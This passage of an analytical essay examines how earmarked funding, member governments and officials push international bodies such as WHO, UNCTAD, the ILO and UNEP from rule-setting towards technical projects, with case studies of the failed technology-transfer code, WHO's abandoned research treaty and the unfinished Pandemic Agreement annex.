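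In 2022 WHO members agreed to reverse the trend by raising dues in steps to 50% of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved a 20% increase for the 2024–25 budget and, in May 2025, another 20% for 2026–27 (WHO, 2025). Dues now make up 40% of the $4.2 billion base budget, according to Health Policy Watch's *US Absence Casts Shadow Over ‘Historic’ World Health Assembly*. That budget excludes emergency appeals and polio programmes, which bring the total to $6.2 billion, so dues cover only about a quarter of WHO's planned spending.

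The share of WHO's base budget covered by members' dues has also risen because the budget shrank. In January 2025 the United States, WHO's largest contributor, announced it would withdraw, and WHO soon judged it was unlikely to receive the dues the country still owed. Members cut the planned base budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The same dues would have covered less than a third of the original plan.

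*WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that a year later WHO was on course to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026, and its base budget was still $420 million short. Members had paid only about 70% of the dues they owed, with more than $184 million unpaid for 2025 alone. In May 2027, members will decide on the next increase in dues.

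Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told WHO's board in February 2026 that without the higher dues "we would have been in a far worse situation". UN News (2026) reported that WHO had raised about 85% of its core budget, but that emergency preparedness, antimicrobial resistance and climate resilience remained underfunded. WHO had described similar "pockets of poverty" in 2025, when it had financing for 96% of its base programmes. Earmarks help explain why a nearly full budget can have such gaps, since a surplus in one programme can't cover a shortfall in another. But the underfunded areas include a good deal of practical work, so the gaps don't simply show projects crowding out rules.

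WHO may become a useful test of whether control over money shapes what an international body does. If it does, WHO's rule-setting and assessment should recover as governments pay higher dues, though the staff cuts would hide any such effect for now. The OECD notes that the Gates Foundation has replaced the United States as the largest contributor to WHO's programme budget, which gives one private donor unusual influence even as dues rise.

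### What studies of earmarking have found

The largest study here, by Heinzel and colleagues, compares projects with other projects. It uses evaluations of 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development lenders approved between 1990 and 2020. At the World Bank, evaluators rated the organisation's own work only about 0.06 points lower on earmarked projects than on comparable core-funded ones, on a scale from 1 to 6. But earmarked projects cost around 1.5 times as much to supervise.

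Of the other four lenders, only the African Development Bank showed a statistically significant fall in ratings, and the estimate for the International Fund for Agricultural Development was slightly positive. The researchers also did not find that earmarking made projects less likely to achieve their objectives. They suspect that the Bank offsets some of the burden by giving earmarked projects more staff time, which would fit the higher costs.

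Reinsberg and Siauwijaya studied whole organisations, using 64 assessments of 32 bodies from 2009 to 2021. They analysed the quality of processes (planning, management, monitoring and learning) separately from outcomes. A one-standard-deviation increase in earmarking was associated with a drop of over a third of a standard deviation in process quality, but they found no effect on outcomes. The process result still held, though with less certainty, when they used a statistical method meant to separate causation from correlation.

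These studies give good reason to think that earmarking makes organisations more cumbersome, but they don't measure whether it moves staff and money from rule-setting to projects. A body that had stopped setting standards would still score well in both studies if it ran its earmarked projects efficiently.

Operational work could also attract earmarked funding, rather than result from it. The World Food Programme gets so much earmarked money partly because it delivers food, which donors can easily fund by country or emergency. Heavily earmarked bodies would therefore do more operational work than others even if earmarks had changed nothing. A better test than comparing organisations would be to follow the same ones over time and check whether rule-setting jobs decline after earmarked income rises. Liu's job advertisements, once recoded, could supply the data on jobs.

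### Disputed work on voluntary money

Donors can earmark money for contentious work, for example by paying lawyers to draft a safety standard or scientists to assess a dangerous technology. The secretariat of the UN climate treaty (UNFCCC), which supports negotiations among other tasks, seems to be a partial example. The UNFCCC's *Programme budget for the biennium 2026–2027* responds to auditors who found that the secretariat's growing dependence on supplementary funding was causing operational problems. Some of that voluntary money probably supports work on rules, though the evidence is indirect. The drawback of such funding is that states that dislike a standard can say the donor bought it.

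WHO is a stronger counterexample. In May 2025, after decades of dependence on earmarked money, its members adopted a pandemic agreement. They also approved a plan on climate and health that Saudi Arabia, with Russian support, had tried to delay. The plan passed by 104 votes to 0, with 19 abstentions, according to Health Policy Watch. The pandemic agreement can't open for ratification until members settle an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines and treatments. They were still negotiating in November 2026 and hoped to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The delay comes from disagreement over the terms, which more core funding wouldn't resolve.

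Regular income doesn't help a body adopt rules that a determined member can veto. Members' dues pay for most of the World Trade Organization's budget, yet a few members have kept agreements on investment and electronic commerce out of its rulebook.

Money probably matters more after a treaty is negotiated than during the negotiations, because governments send their own diplomats to draft it and the secretariat's costs are modest. Inspections, country reviews and regular assessments need permanent staff, whom a body can't easily keep on short-term grants or on an unstable budget like that of the Global Partnership on AI. This is a reason to pay for such work from dues and account for it separately from donors' projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with its separate budgets. But Graham expects that a general shift back to core money would leave the UN with less money overall,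 because many donors give only if they can choose how the UN spends it.

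## Why do governments and officials choose technical work over political disputes?

Decision-making procedures and earmarked money make it easier to start projects than to adopt rules, but someone still has to prefer the projects. Governments may prefer them because a rule would harm their interests. Officials may have other reasons, such as a wish to protect their organisation's future or a sincere belief that it should stay out of politics. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether governments or officials drove the choice, because the result can look the same.

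### How a reluctant government can avoid a rule

A government has at least three ways to avoid a rule without openly rejecting cooperation. It can join a body in order to limit it, keep rule-making in a forum where it has more influence, or offer help instead of accepting obligations.

Joining an international technology body gives a government a say in the drafting, and a veto if the body decides by consensus. The United States, for instance, joined the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 after first opposing it. But when a powerful government joins, it makes the body look more important, and other members may pressure it to accept what they want.

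Member governments can also hold back an established body. Liu recounts that American officials accused the International Monetary Fund of "mission creep" even under President Biden, whose administration supported international cooperation on climate change. In 2023 Jay Shambaugh, a senior Treasury official, said that "the IMF should not be experts on climate issues". Staff also told Liu that the United States had repeatedly warned the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, against climate work unrelated to labour. American officials may have sincerely wanted a sensible division of labour, since a government can support climate rules without wanting them to come from the Fund.

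A government that accepts the need for rules may still want to choose who writes them. Its influence in a forum depends on the other members, the voting rules and the other issues it can bargain over. Rich countries are easily outvoted in the UN General Assembly but have far more leverage in trade talks. Western governments aren't the only ones to choose forums strategically. Liu notes that China accepts international governance of AI only through the UN.

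Offering help instead of obligations works when some states own a technology and others lack it. The owners want to avoid rules about how they share it, and the others want the technology or at least the skills to use it. A project can satisfy both, because the owners pay for some training or equipment without signing anything that binds their companies, and the recipients get something now instead of a rule that might never come. But the bargain is unequal, because the owners can end a project much more easily than they could get out of a treaty.

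### What each side wanted from the technology code

Governments spent years negotiating a UN code of conduct on the transfer of technology but never adopted it. According to UNCTAD's *Draft International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1988), the idea grew out of the spread of technology to developing countries in the late 1950s and 1960s. Some of their governments decided that foreign suppliers were imposing abusive terms because local firms had little bargaining power or regulation was too weak. They passed national laws against such terms and then pressed for an international code.

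In 1974 the UN General Assembly included the code in its programme for a New International Economic Order, which set out developing countries' demands for a fairer world economy. Detailed talks began in 1976 under the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). Developing countries negotiated as the Group of 77, developed market economies as Group B, and the Soviet bloc as Group D. China negotiated separately.

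Geoffrey Oldham recalls in the STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD-III, Santiago* that the Group of 77 wanted a mandatory code, while Group B wanted a voluntary one, "if it was going to exist at all". The Pugwash movement, a network of scientists concerned with world affairs, wrote its own draft to try to break the impasse. Group B barely wanted a code, and it seems to have stayed in the long talks in order to limit it, although some of its members may also have seen value in common standards.

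Chapter 4 was the most disputed part. It listed fourteen practices that the parties to a technology deal should avoid. One was the grant-back clause, under which the buyer of a licence must hand any improvements back to the seller. Others included bans on exporting the product and requirements to buy other goods from the same supplier. Negotiators agreed on nearly all the list but not on how to decide when a listed practice was unacceptable.

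Developing countries favoured a "development test", based on a practice's effect on the receiving country's economy and technology. Developed countries favoured a "competition test", under which, as in their own antitrust laws, a restriction was objectionable only if it went beyond what the seller needed to protect its intellectual property and significantly reduced competition. Suppose a licence lets a firm make water pumps but forbids it to export them. The lost exports would count against the licence under the development test, but it might pass the competition test if plenty of other firms sold pumps.

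Countries also disagreed over Chapter 9, which covered disputes. Developing countries originally wanted the law and courts of the receiving country to govern technology contracts. Developed countries wanted companies to be free to choose the law and to use private arbitration. In 1985 the conference's president produced a compromise that would let companies choose the law but would not let their choice override national rules that no contract can set aside.

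### How the talks ended

The conference held six sessions between 1978 and 1985. At the last, from 13 May to 5 June 1985, the groups came fairly close to agreement on chapter 4 of the draft. UNCTAD reported a broad understanding that companies should avoid the listed practices when these were "unduly restrictive" and harmed the transfer of technology. The draft also named development and competition together as criteria, though the wording on competition remained open.

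The talks broke down over dealings between a parent company and its subsidiaries. One version of the text treated restrictions between them as appropriate because of their special relationship, while the other accepted them only if they complied with national laws and declared development policies. Raghavan (1985), in *United Nations*, reported that negotiators worked on this point through Friday night and gave up at 4 a.m. on Saturday. Sources in the Group of 77 named the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States as the hard-liners, though this is only one side's account.

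Ten years later, UNCTAD's *Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1995) described the main disagreement as the choice between the two tests and did not mention subsidiaries. The two explanations are closely connected. A parent and its subsidiary don't normally compete, so restrictions between them do little harm to competition, but those restrictions can still hold back the host country's industry. Experts whom UNCTAD consulted in 1987 concluded that a competition test would make chapter 4 "logically inapplicable" to firms under common control. By agreeing to exempt multinationals, developing countries would therefore have given up much of what they were arguing for.

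The same experts proposed a compromise: the code would use a competition test, and each government could still apply a development test under its own laws. But by then developing countries needed the code less, or were in a weaker position to insist on it. Foreign debt, slow growth and low investment had pushed many to shift from controlling foreign investors to attracting them. UNCTAD's members in 1992 and the General Assembly in 1993 concluded that the conditions for full agreement did not exist. In September 1995 UNCTAD's Secretary-General recommended formally suspending the negotiations.

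Governments had meanwhile written rules on the subject elsewhere. Intellectual property was on the agenda of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade by 1987, and in 1994 governments adopted the TRIPS agreement, which linked intellectual property protection to trade rights and obligations. TRIPS lets governments act against licensing terms that harm competition, and gives three examples of such terms, compared with the code's fourteen. UNCTAD acknowledged that TRIPS settled the long debate in favour of the competition test.

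Developed countries that had resisted even a modest UN code obtained binding rules much closer to their own views in trade talks, which is fairly good evidence that the forum mattered. It doesn't prove that they turned to those talks to escape the code, since the growth of software and biotechnology had given them a separate reason to seek stronger protection.

After trying to negotiate rules for the owners of technology, UNCTAD turned to less contentious work. Its members set up a working group on investment and technology transfer, which studied how developing countries could attract investment and build technological skills. The group offered findings "without putting forward any prescriptive solutions". It also suggested further studies and technical assistance, particularly to help poorer countries implement TRIPS, which governments had negotiated outside UNCTAD.

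The outcome only partly fits the idea of trading rules for access. The technology owners avoided the obligations, and the poorer countries got the prospect of some help. But UNCTAD described no explicit exchange, and its working group mostly provided analysis rather than technology. The shift in developing countries' own policies probably mattered at least as much as any such trade. Some of those countries still drew on the draft for their national laws, and companies used it as a reference in contract negotiations.

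### How officials keep politics at a distance

Governments disputed the code, while UNCTAD's staff kept trying to rescue it. Elsewhere, officials themselves seem to avoid political disputes. Political scientists call this depoliticisation, which means presenting a political question as a technical one or avoiding it in favour of technical work. The concept comes mainly from research on national politics. Matt Wood and Matthew Flinders, for example, distinguish three forms: politicians hand decisions to technocrats, public debate about an issue fades, or only one way of describing the issue remains.

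Marieke Louis and Lucile Maertens applied the concept to international bodies in *Why International Organizations Hate Politics* (2021). Maertens worked as a research assistant at the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) for three months in 2011, and Louis attended conferences and meetings of the International Labour Organization (ILO) between 2011 and 2013. They point out that the two organisations have little in common. The ILO dates from 1919, sets labour standards and gives employers and workers seats alongside governments. UNEP is a small programme that the UN created in 1972.

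Delegates and staff at both organizations insisted that their work wasn't political. A Nigerian government representative at the ILO told Louis that "we are not here talking of political issues per se", only technical ones related to labour. If governments' own delegates talk this way, the habit can't come from the secretariat alone.

One practice Louis and Maertens identify is claiming expertise, which includes interpreting political problems as technical ones. The ILO's 2016 to 2020 programme for China had the rule of law and fundamental rights at work among its priorities, but it carefully avoided workers' freedom to form their own associations and the independence of those associations from the state. Its indicators of progress included "harmonious labour relations" and a review of how China set minimum wages. This comes close to a retreat in the sense used here, since technical targets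 replaced a contested right.

Another practice is "formatting neutrality", which means presenting advice as information by using maps, factsheets, lists of best practices and similar formats. The ILO runs a helpdesk that answers companies' questions about labour standards. Its manager stressed that "we don't make up questions, we only answer real ones", but the answers still contain advice. In one case where national law set a lower minimum age for work than the international standard, the helpdesk suggested that the company employ nobody under 15, talk to employers' federations and perhaps reconsider its operations in that country.

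Members use the last practice, gaining time, as much as officials do. In the 1960s the ILO began negotiating reform of its Governing Body, where newly independent countries wanted more influence. Members kept extending the talks until they adopted an amendment in 1986, but it never took effect, mainly because the most powerful countries did not ratify it. The Governing Body had meanwhile grown from 24 seats in 1919 to 122, but government seats had barely kept ahead of the growth in ILO membership. They equalled 28.6% of the number of member states in 1919 and 29.9% when Louis and Maertens were writing. Delay let governments that were content with the existing arrangement keep it without rejecting reform outright.

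### What officials gain from technical work

Louis and Maertens identify three kinds of purpose behind these practices. Some are practical, because people who disagree about politics can often still cooperate on a technical task, an idea from the functionalist theory of international organisation. Others concern legitimacy, because an organisation that looks expert and neutral can win recognition and take on new work ahead of its rivals. The third kind concerns responsibility, which officials can avoid by saying that members made the decision or that somebody else was supposed to carry it out.

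The researchers don't assume that officials consciously pursue these aims. Their many cases come from separate projects rather than a structured comparison, so the cases are better evidence of how depoliticisation works than of how common it is or which purpose matters most.

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore put more weight on bureaucratic culture. In *Rules for the World* (2004), they argue that international officials have authority partly because they appear to serve others impartially rather than exercise power. Officials therefore have good reason to protect that appearance, even though, they write, "there often is no neutral stance one could take". Rules, routines and shared professional training also affect which problems officials notice and which solutions seem obvious to them. The International Monetary Fund presented its advice as technical, and an economist who gave it could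 sincerely have thought it was just good economics, but the advice steered economies towards a particular market-based model.

In *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), a study of development projects in Lesotho, James Ferguson concluded that agencies treated poverty as a technical problem and that their projects extended the power of the state without anyone having planned it. Critics replied that he left too little room for the choices of the people involved.

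Liu argues, based on 14 interviews with staff who had worked at 11 organisations, that senior officials enter new fields to keep the attention of their organisation's most powerful member, because budgets and careers depend on that attention. Two former senior officials of the International Monetary Fund said that when there was no crisis its leaders "need to look for other things to do".

Liu tested the argument on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using the job advertisements described earlier. The test covered organisations that didn't already specialise in AI, and it treated the member with the largest economy as each organisation's leading member. Where the leading member had begun to give AI more attention in its UN speeches, the share of new work on AI and telecommunications rose by about 24 percentage points relative to a control group of organisations whose work had little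 to do with the subject. Organisations whose leading member had not done so showed no comparable rise. A similar test around the 2015 Paris climate negotiations found an increase of about 14 points in climate work.

The AI result depends partly on Liu's judgement about how to classify the United States, China and Indonesia. All three mentioned AI in their speeches, but Liu counted them as not giving priority to international AI governance. That is defensible, given America's preference for industry-led regulation and China's insistence on working through the UN.

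If Liu is right, officials moved into climate change, a contentious issue, when their leading member cared about it. They may therefore be avoiding trouble with that member rather than controversy in general. A secretariat would then willingly take up rule-setting if a powerful government wanted it, but the job data can't confirm this because they don't separate rule-setting from other work.

### Technical language as a way of doing politics

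Officials can also use technical language to pursue politics. UNEP sends experts to assess environmental damage after wars. Its staff describe this work as neutral, but the assessments include recommendations about how to govern a country. In its 2003 assessment of Afghanistan, UNEP recommended recognising environmental rights in the national constitution. In its 2007 assessment of Sudan, it called for better legislation, and for investment in environmental management to support peace in Darfur. The director of the UNEP branch responsible told Maertens that the programme was "more accepted" because it was "less political". A neutral reputation may have persuaded governments to listen to UNEP on questions where they would have turned away a more openly political body.

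Some member states opposed strong environmental standards for UN peacekeeping missions, so the UN's peacekeeping departments circulated recommendations as "best practices", which attracted less debate. UNESCO officials called in outside bioethics experts, according to research by Annabelle Littoz-Monnet that Louis and Maertens discuss. This made the work look scientific and drew attention away from the political decision to take up bioethics at all.

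Technical language is therefore poor evidence that a body has retreated, since it can accompany a wider mandate as easily as a narrower one. A better test is whether the body still asks governments or companies to change what they do. However, a government that never openly agreed to a recommendation can ignore it with few consequences, and using technical language to avoid open disputes may stop working once reluctant members notice it.

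### Telling officials' preferences from members' orders

It can be misleading to blame officials for technical arguments, because members sometimes make them while officials take the other side. This happened at the ILO in 2006, when members were negotiating a convention on safety at work and a late resolution called for an end to all future use of asbestos. Workers' representatives, most governments and the ILO's secretariat supported it. The employers' group and the governments of Canada, Switzerland and China objected that a ban raised technical, medical and legal questions, and they asked for expert opinion that the ILO could not provide. The resolution passed anyway.

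Such open disagreement is unusual, so researchers need other evidence, such as early drafts. If a secretariat proposed a rule and members replaced it with a pilot project, the members are responsible. If the first draft contained only the pilot, officials may have preferred it, or they may have expected members to veto anything more. Officials' choices on matters that members leave to them can help distinguish these two explanations. Governments usually approve an organisation's budget and staff numbers but, as Liu found, pay little attention to the design of individual jobs. Officials who wanted to work on rules could therefore at least recruit people able to do so.

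Liu compared the job advertisements of 90 organisations with records of 342,812 earmarked contributions. More earmarked money for climate work did not predict a greater focus on climate one, two or three years later, so donors apparently did not bring about the change simply by paying for it. However, officials could have shifted towards climate work in the hope of attracting money later, and governments can make their wishes known in other ways, such as through instructions.

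Cases in which a powerful member changes its mind while the staff and decision rules stay the same could help separate members' influence from officials' own preferences. The fall in climate hiring at American-led development bodies after the 2016 election suggests that officials follow such a member, at least when it loses interest. The reverse case would reveal more about officials' preferences. If a leading member began pressing for a hard rule and the secretariat kept producing toolkits, it would be difficult to argue that the officials were only obeying orders. Interviews are less reliable on this point, because an official who says that members would never have allowed a rule may be describing a real constraint or avoiding responsibility.

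## How did the World Health Organization go from a proposed research treaty to demonstration projects?

In April 2012, an expert group that the World Health Organization's members had commissioned recommended a binding treaty to finance research into diseases of the poor. Some governments then formally proposed one. In May 2013, the members settled for a research observatory, a few demonstration projects and a promise to meet again by 2016. The main early drafts from the dispute are on record.

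### Why companies neglect diseases of the poor

*Innovation and Access to Medicines for Neglected Populations* (Moon, Bermudez and 't Hoen, 2012) explains how most new medicines are developed. Governments pay for early research in public laboratories and universities. Companies take up promising leads, run clinical trials and sell the successful products, usually under patents that keep competitors out and prices high. Companies rely on those prices to recover their research spending, so they have little reason to study diseases whose patients could never afford the medicines. In 2010, research on these neglected diseases received about $3 billion, roughly 2% of global spending.

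Patents on medicines became more uniform after 1995, when the TRIPS agreement began requiring most World Trade Organization members to grant them for at least 20 years. One argument for the requirement was that countries should not benefit from research without helping to pay for it. Moon and colleagues accept that patents reduce this free-riding, but object that a company may charge the same price in India as in the United States.

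The market is only one cause of the mismatch between health research and need. Public and charitable funders supply more than 80% of the money for neglected diseases, but they rarely set priorities together, as Viergever (2013) points out in *The mismatch between the health research and development (R&D) that is needed*. In 2011, research funding for diarrhoeal diseases came to about $2 for each year of healthy life lost to them, compared with nearly $14 for HIV.

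"Delinkage" means funding research by means other than the product's price. Suppose a medicine costs $200 million to develop and $1 per course to make, and 10 million people need it. If they all buy it, the company has to charge $21 per course to recover its costs. If only 2 million can afford it, the company has to charge $101, which excludes still more people. Under delinkage, governments would pay the $200 million through grants or a prize and let any manufacturer make the medicine, so competition would push the price towards $1.

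Non-profit partnerships were already working roughly this way. Between 2003 and 2011 the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative spent €100 million and developed six products, most of them new combinations of drugs. But it relied on donors. Under delinkage someone still has to pay the $200 million bill, and the dispute at WHO was largely about which governments would have to pay it.

### What the experts recommended

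The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, set up the Consultative Expert Working Group on Research and Development: Financing and Coordination in 2010. Governments had been discussing these issues at WHO for most of a decade, and an earlier expert group had reported on them. In the preface to WHO's *Research and Development to Meet Health Needs in Developing Countries* (2012), the new group's chairs wrote that they wanted to bring the debate, "if not to closure, to a head".

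*A New Deal for Global Health R&D?* (Røttingen and Chamas, 2012) summarises the chairs' proposals. Every country would spend at least 0.01% of its GDP on research into the health needs of developing countries, which would double existing investment. Researchers would put their results in the public domain or license them freely. Prizes and patent pools, which let several manufacturers license a product, would supplement the patent system.

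The group also wanted countries to put 20% to 50% of the money into a pooled fund, according to *Beyond access to medicines* (Regmi, Kaas–Hansen and Iversen, 2013). For example, a country with a GDP of $1 trillion would owe $100 million a year and pay $20 million to $50 million of it into the pool. A WHO observatory would track who was researching what, and a new advisory body would use its data to recommend priorities.

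All this would go into a binding convention. Røttingen and Chamas recognised that governments make clear promises when these aren't binding and water them down when they are. They called this a Catch-22 and said it was time to break it, but their main suggestion was political leadership. Moon and colleagues had a more practical idea for encouraging countries to take part. Those that contributed would pay less for the resulting medicines than those that stayed out.

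WHO's constitution allows two-thirds of its members to adopt a convention, which any state can then decline to join. No single government could therefore have vetoed the research treaty, but the treaty could have raised little money without the main contributors.

### Who opposed the convention

At the Assembly in May 2012, governments submitted four competing drafts. Observers' notes in Global Health Watch's *13.14 Consultative Expert Working Group on Research and Development* record that Kenya proposed a WHO convention and the Union of South American Nations proposed a binding agreement. The other two drafts, one from Switzerland and one from Australia, Canada, Japan, Monaco and the United States, did not mention a binding instrument. Congo, speaking for the African region, said most African countries supported a binding instrument.

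The opponents gave different reasons. Switzerland thought it was risky to open negotiations before countries had a clear idea of what they wanted. Japan asked for more analysis of feasibility and cost. The European Union wanted better information on research spending.

The United States objected most broadly. Its chief negotiator, Nils Daulaire, rejected binding contributions, anything resembling a "globally-collected tax", and a single pooled fund, which he thought unlikely to produce the needed discoveries. His full statement, in HuffPost's *Obama Administration Blocks Global Health Fund To Fight Disease In Developing Nations*, also proposed steps that countries could take "at smaller scale" and possibly expand later, which was already close to the idea of a demonstration project.

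American opposition is puzzling because the United States had the least to pay. It already spent over $1.5 billion a year on neglected diseases and was the only country to meet the 0.01% target. By Daulaire's own figures, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa would together have had to spend over $1.4 billion a year under the proposal. HuffPost suggested that drug companies feared a precedent, because governments that saw research financed without patents might resist patents elsewhere. Daulaire conceded that patents would do little for neglected diseases. The HuffPost explanation is plausible but unproven, and a general objection to compulsory payments would be enough to explain the American position.

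The Assembly agreed to consult WHO's regions and hold another meeting. WHO's *Report of the regional committee discussions* (2012) shows that members were divided. The South-East Asian committee supported treaty negotiations in principle, the European committee considered a treaty premature, and the Americas were split. One European government argued that a convention would be slow to negotiate and hard to ratify, while the needs were immediate. This was a serious argument for a smaller scheme, provided that governments funded it promptly.

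### How members settled on projects

Representatives of 81 member states met in Geneva in November 2012 and agreed on a draft resolution by consensus. They strongly advised against reopening it, according to WHO's *Report of the open-ended meeting of Member States* (2012). WHO officials had prepared an options paper for the meeting, but the governments' drafts from May show that opposition to a convention came from member states.

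The Assembly adopted the resolution in May 2013 with few changes. In the final text, in WHO's *Extract from document WHA66/2013/REC/1* (2016), it asked the Director-General to create the observatory and develop standards for classifying health research. It also asked for "a few" demonstration projects that could begin immediately. Members would contribute money voluntarily. The text did not mention a convention, but members agreed to meet again before May 2016 to discuss "remaining issues". The medical charity MSF called the draft minimalist and warned that it could postpone talks on a convention until 2016.

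Three days before the Assembly ended, the United States surprised other delegations by proposing a technical meeting to choose the projects. Hermann (2013) reported in *World Health Assembly* that the projects were to promote delinkage, share knowledge openly, propose pooled funding and be suitable for expansion. Daulaire said they would test whether coordination was feasible and whether governments would pay, and that without substantial new money from members, "we will need to scale back our ambitions".

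Some of the treaty's strongest supporters were pleased. James Love, director of the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, welcomed the change, while noting that the Americans had arrived insisting that nobody alter a comma. Germán Velásquez of the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, thought a treaty was still possible and that supporters only had to wait two more years.

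### Six projects and a shortage of money

WHO's *Progress report* (2016) describes the selection. Regional calls produced 22 proposals. In December 2013 experts narrowed these to eight and recommended four, two of which merged because both concerned leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. One of the other four withdrew and the remaining three later qualified, which made six:

- a programme on visceral leishmaniasis, from the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative and the US Food and Drug Administration
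- an open-source search for drugs against diseases of poverty, from the Medicines for Malaria Venture
- affordable diagnostic markers, from African and Chinese research networks
- a vaccine against schistosomiasis, another parasitic disease, from Brazil's Oswaldo Cruz Foundation
- a test for the causes of acute fever, from an Indian institute
- a single-dose malaria cure, from a South African research council

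Health Action International (2013), which campaigns for access to medicines, complained that the selected projects offered little progress. The sixth project gained recognition only in April 2016, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2017).

WHO kept funding for the projects and the observatory outside its regular programme budget and asked members for voluntary contributions.

| Item | US$ million |
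|---|---|
| Needed for the projects and the observatory, 2014 to 2017 | 85 |
| Given to the observatory by France, Switzerland and the United States | 0.82 |
| Given or pledged to the fund for both by Brazil, India, Norway, South Africa and Switzerland | 7.45 |
| Matching grants from Norway and Switzerland | 1.02 |
| Further matching grants, if developing countries gave more | 1.56 |
| Shortfall | about 74 |

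Governments had promised about 13% of what WHO needed. The United States, which had challenged everyone to contribute money, gave some to the observatory but does not appear among the contributors to the projects' fund, though it was still the largest funder of such research. Knowledge Ecology International reported that Britain and the United States called for new donors at one WHO discussion of the projects.

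By April 2016 three projects had received funding, and two more were waiting for contributions. WHO reported that all six projects were at different stages and named no finished medicine, vaccine or test. In May 2017 Marie-Paule Kieny, a senior WHO official, told the Assembly that members had pledged nothing beyond the $11 million already raised. *Health R&D Still Underfunded* (Saez, 2017) reported that the South African malaria project would get no more money and would close "unfortunately unfinished". Some of the other projects belonged to organisations with their own donors, so they could continue without WHO, which makes it hard to credit the WHO scheme with any later success.

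The pooled fund made even less progress. At members' request, WHO's tropical disease research programme, which WHO runs with UNICEF, the UN Development Programme and the World Bank, studied how it could host a voluntary fund. Its scenarios ranged from only setting priorities to managing between $15 million and $500 million a year. Even the smallest fund would have needed more money each year than governments had promised over about three years.

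Accounts of the fund's fate differ. Robinson (2017), who worked for a coalition promoting global health research, reported that Kieny had announced an end to work on both the fund and the first round of projects. Saez reported that a planned expert committee would still study whether a voluntary fund was feasible. Both may be right, since WHO could have stopped preparing the fund while leaving the idea to the committee. Either way, no fund was operating five years after the experts' report. The observatory, which WHO had launched in January 2017, survived, but WHO lacked the money to expand it quickly.

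### Did the projects test the treaty or replace it?

The main reason to call the projects a test is that their selection criteria included delinkage, open knowledge and pooled funding, all principles of the proposed convention. GHTC, the coalition Robinson worked for, also described the projects as a way to show how a pooled fund would work. Before committing permanently to a treaty, governments had reason to want evidence that publicly financed research could produce affordable medicines.

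Later events give this reading limited support. WHO reported in 2016 that two newer initiatives, a plan for research on diseases likely to cause epidemics and a partnership to develop antibiotics, had adopted delinkage, open knowledge and licensing for access as basic principles. But the antibiotics partnership also drew on the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which had been developing medicines this way since 2003, so the principles would probably have spread to some extent without the demonstration projects.

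The projects were a poor test of the treaty's central idea, compulsory payment, because they relied on voluntary funding. The $74 million shortfall might mean that governments placed little value on the research, or that each was waiting for the others to pay. Supporters wanted a treaty because they expected voluntary funding to fall short.

Another encouraging result was that Brazil, India and South Africa all contributed, since Washington had wanted middle-income countries to pay more. However, each also had a national institution leading one of the projects, so their contributions are weak evidence that they would pay for research elsewhere.

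A real test would also have had to lead to a decision. The 2013 resolution asked for progress reports on the projects, but members did not specify any result that would lead them to negotiate a convention. At the project review that Knowledge Ecology International described, members discussed delinkage only briefly, and only the Maldives raised it specifically. For the 2016 meeting that members had promised, WHO officials wrote about the observatory, the projects, voluntary funding and coordination, but not a convention. In 2017 campaigners were still asking for a meeting on the issues left over from the experts' report.

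The other reading, that the projects took the treaty off the agenda, therefore fits the later record better, but it can exaggerate the projects' importance. Opponents had kept a convention out of the Assembly's resolution in 2012, before anyone had chosen a project, and they might well have blocked it again in 2013 without offering an alternative. The projects made that outcome easier to accept because supporters could hope that a successful trial would reopen the question, but Velásquez's two more years passed without treaty talks.

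Regmi and colleagues partly blamed the expert group's presentation. They thought the group had described the treaty as help for poor countries and neglected what rich countries would gain, including new antibiotics and larger contributions from middle-income countries. But the American delegation understood that middle-income countries would contribute more and still objected, so better presentation alone would probably not have been enough.

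### The Pandemic Agreement as a counter-case

In late 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, a special session of the Assembly created a body to negotiate "a WHO convention, agreement or other international instrument" on pandemics, a step WHO's members had refused to take for research. The decision, reproduced in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *World Health Assembly* (2021), cited the same article of WHO's constitution that the experts had wanted to use in 2012. The negotiations produced the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, which WHO describes as legally binding.

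The most likely reason for the different outcome is that Covid had harmed rich and poor countries alike, whereas the research treaty mainly concerned diseases of the poor. But members agreed on a binding text partly by postponing its most disputed section, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing.

The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange. Countries that detect a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return countries would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. A government loses much of its bargaining power once laboratories abroad have its virus samples, so it wants firm promises in advance. As in 2012, the argument is about who benefits from medical research and what they owe for it.

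Negotiators were still working on basic terms in late 2026. WHO (2026) reported that after talks in July, members agreed they needed more discussion. Their September meeting ended without consensus on which pathogens the system would cover, what laboratories and genetic databases would have to do, or how an advisory group would report. The draft covered any pathogen able to spread persistently among humans and cause a pandemic emergency, but members had not decided whether to add examples or exclude influenza.

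Delegates told Third World Network that positions were converging and that there was no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). However, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the agreement's architects was concerned about the delays. In early November, Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). According to WHO, the ninth round, from 2 to 13 November, also ended without a finished annex, though May 2027 remains the target.

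In 2013, members left the "remaining issues" to a later meeting and went ahead with everything else, so opponents of a convention lost nothing by waiting. The Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, cannot be ratified until the annex is finished, which gives governments that want the agreement a reason to settle the disputed part. But governments that dislike the annex can also hold up the whole agreement, and if the talks fail, WHO will have a binding treaty that no country can join.

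## Have climate bodies replaced disputes over technology with technical assistance?

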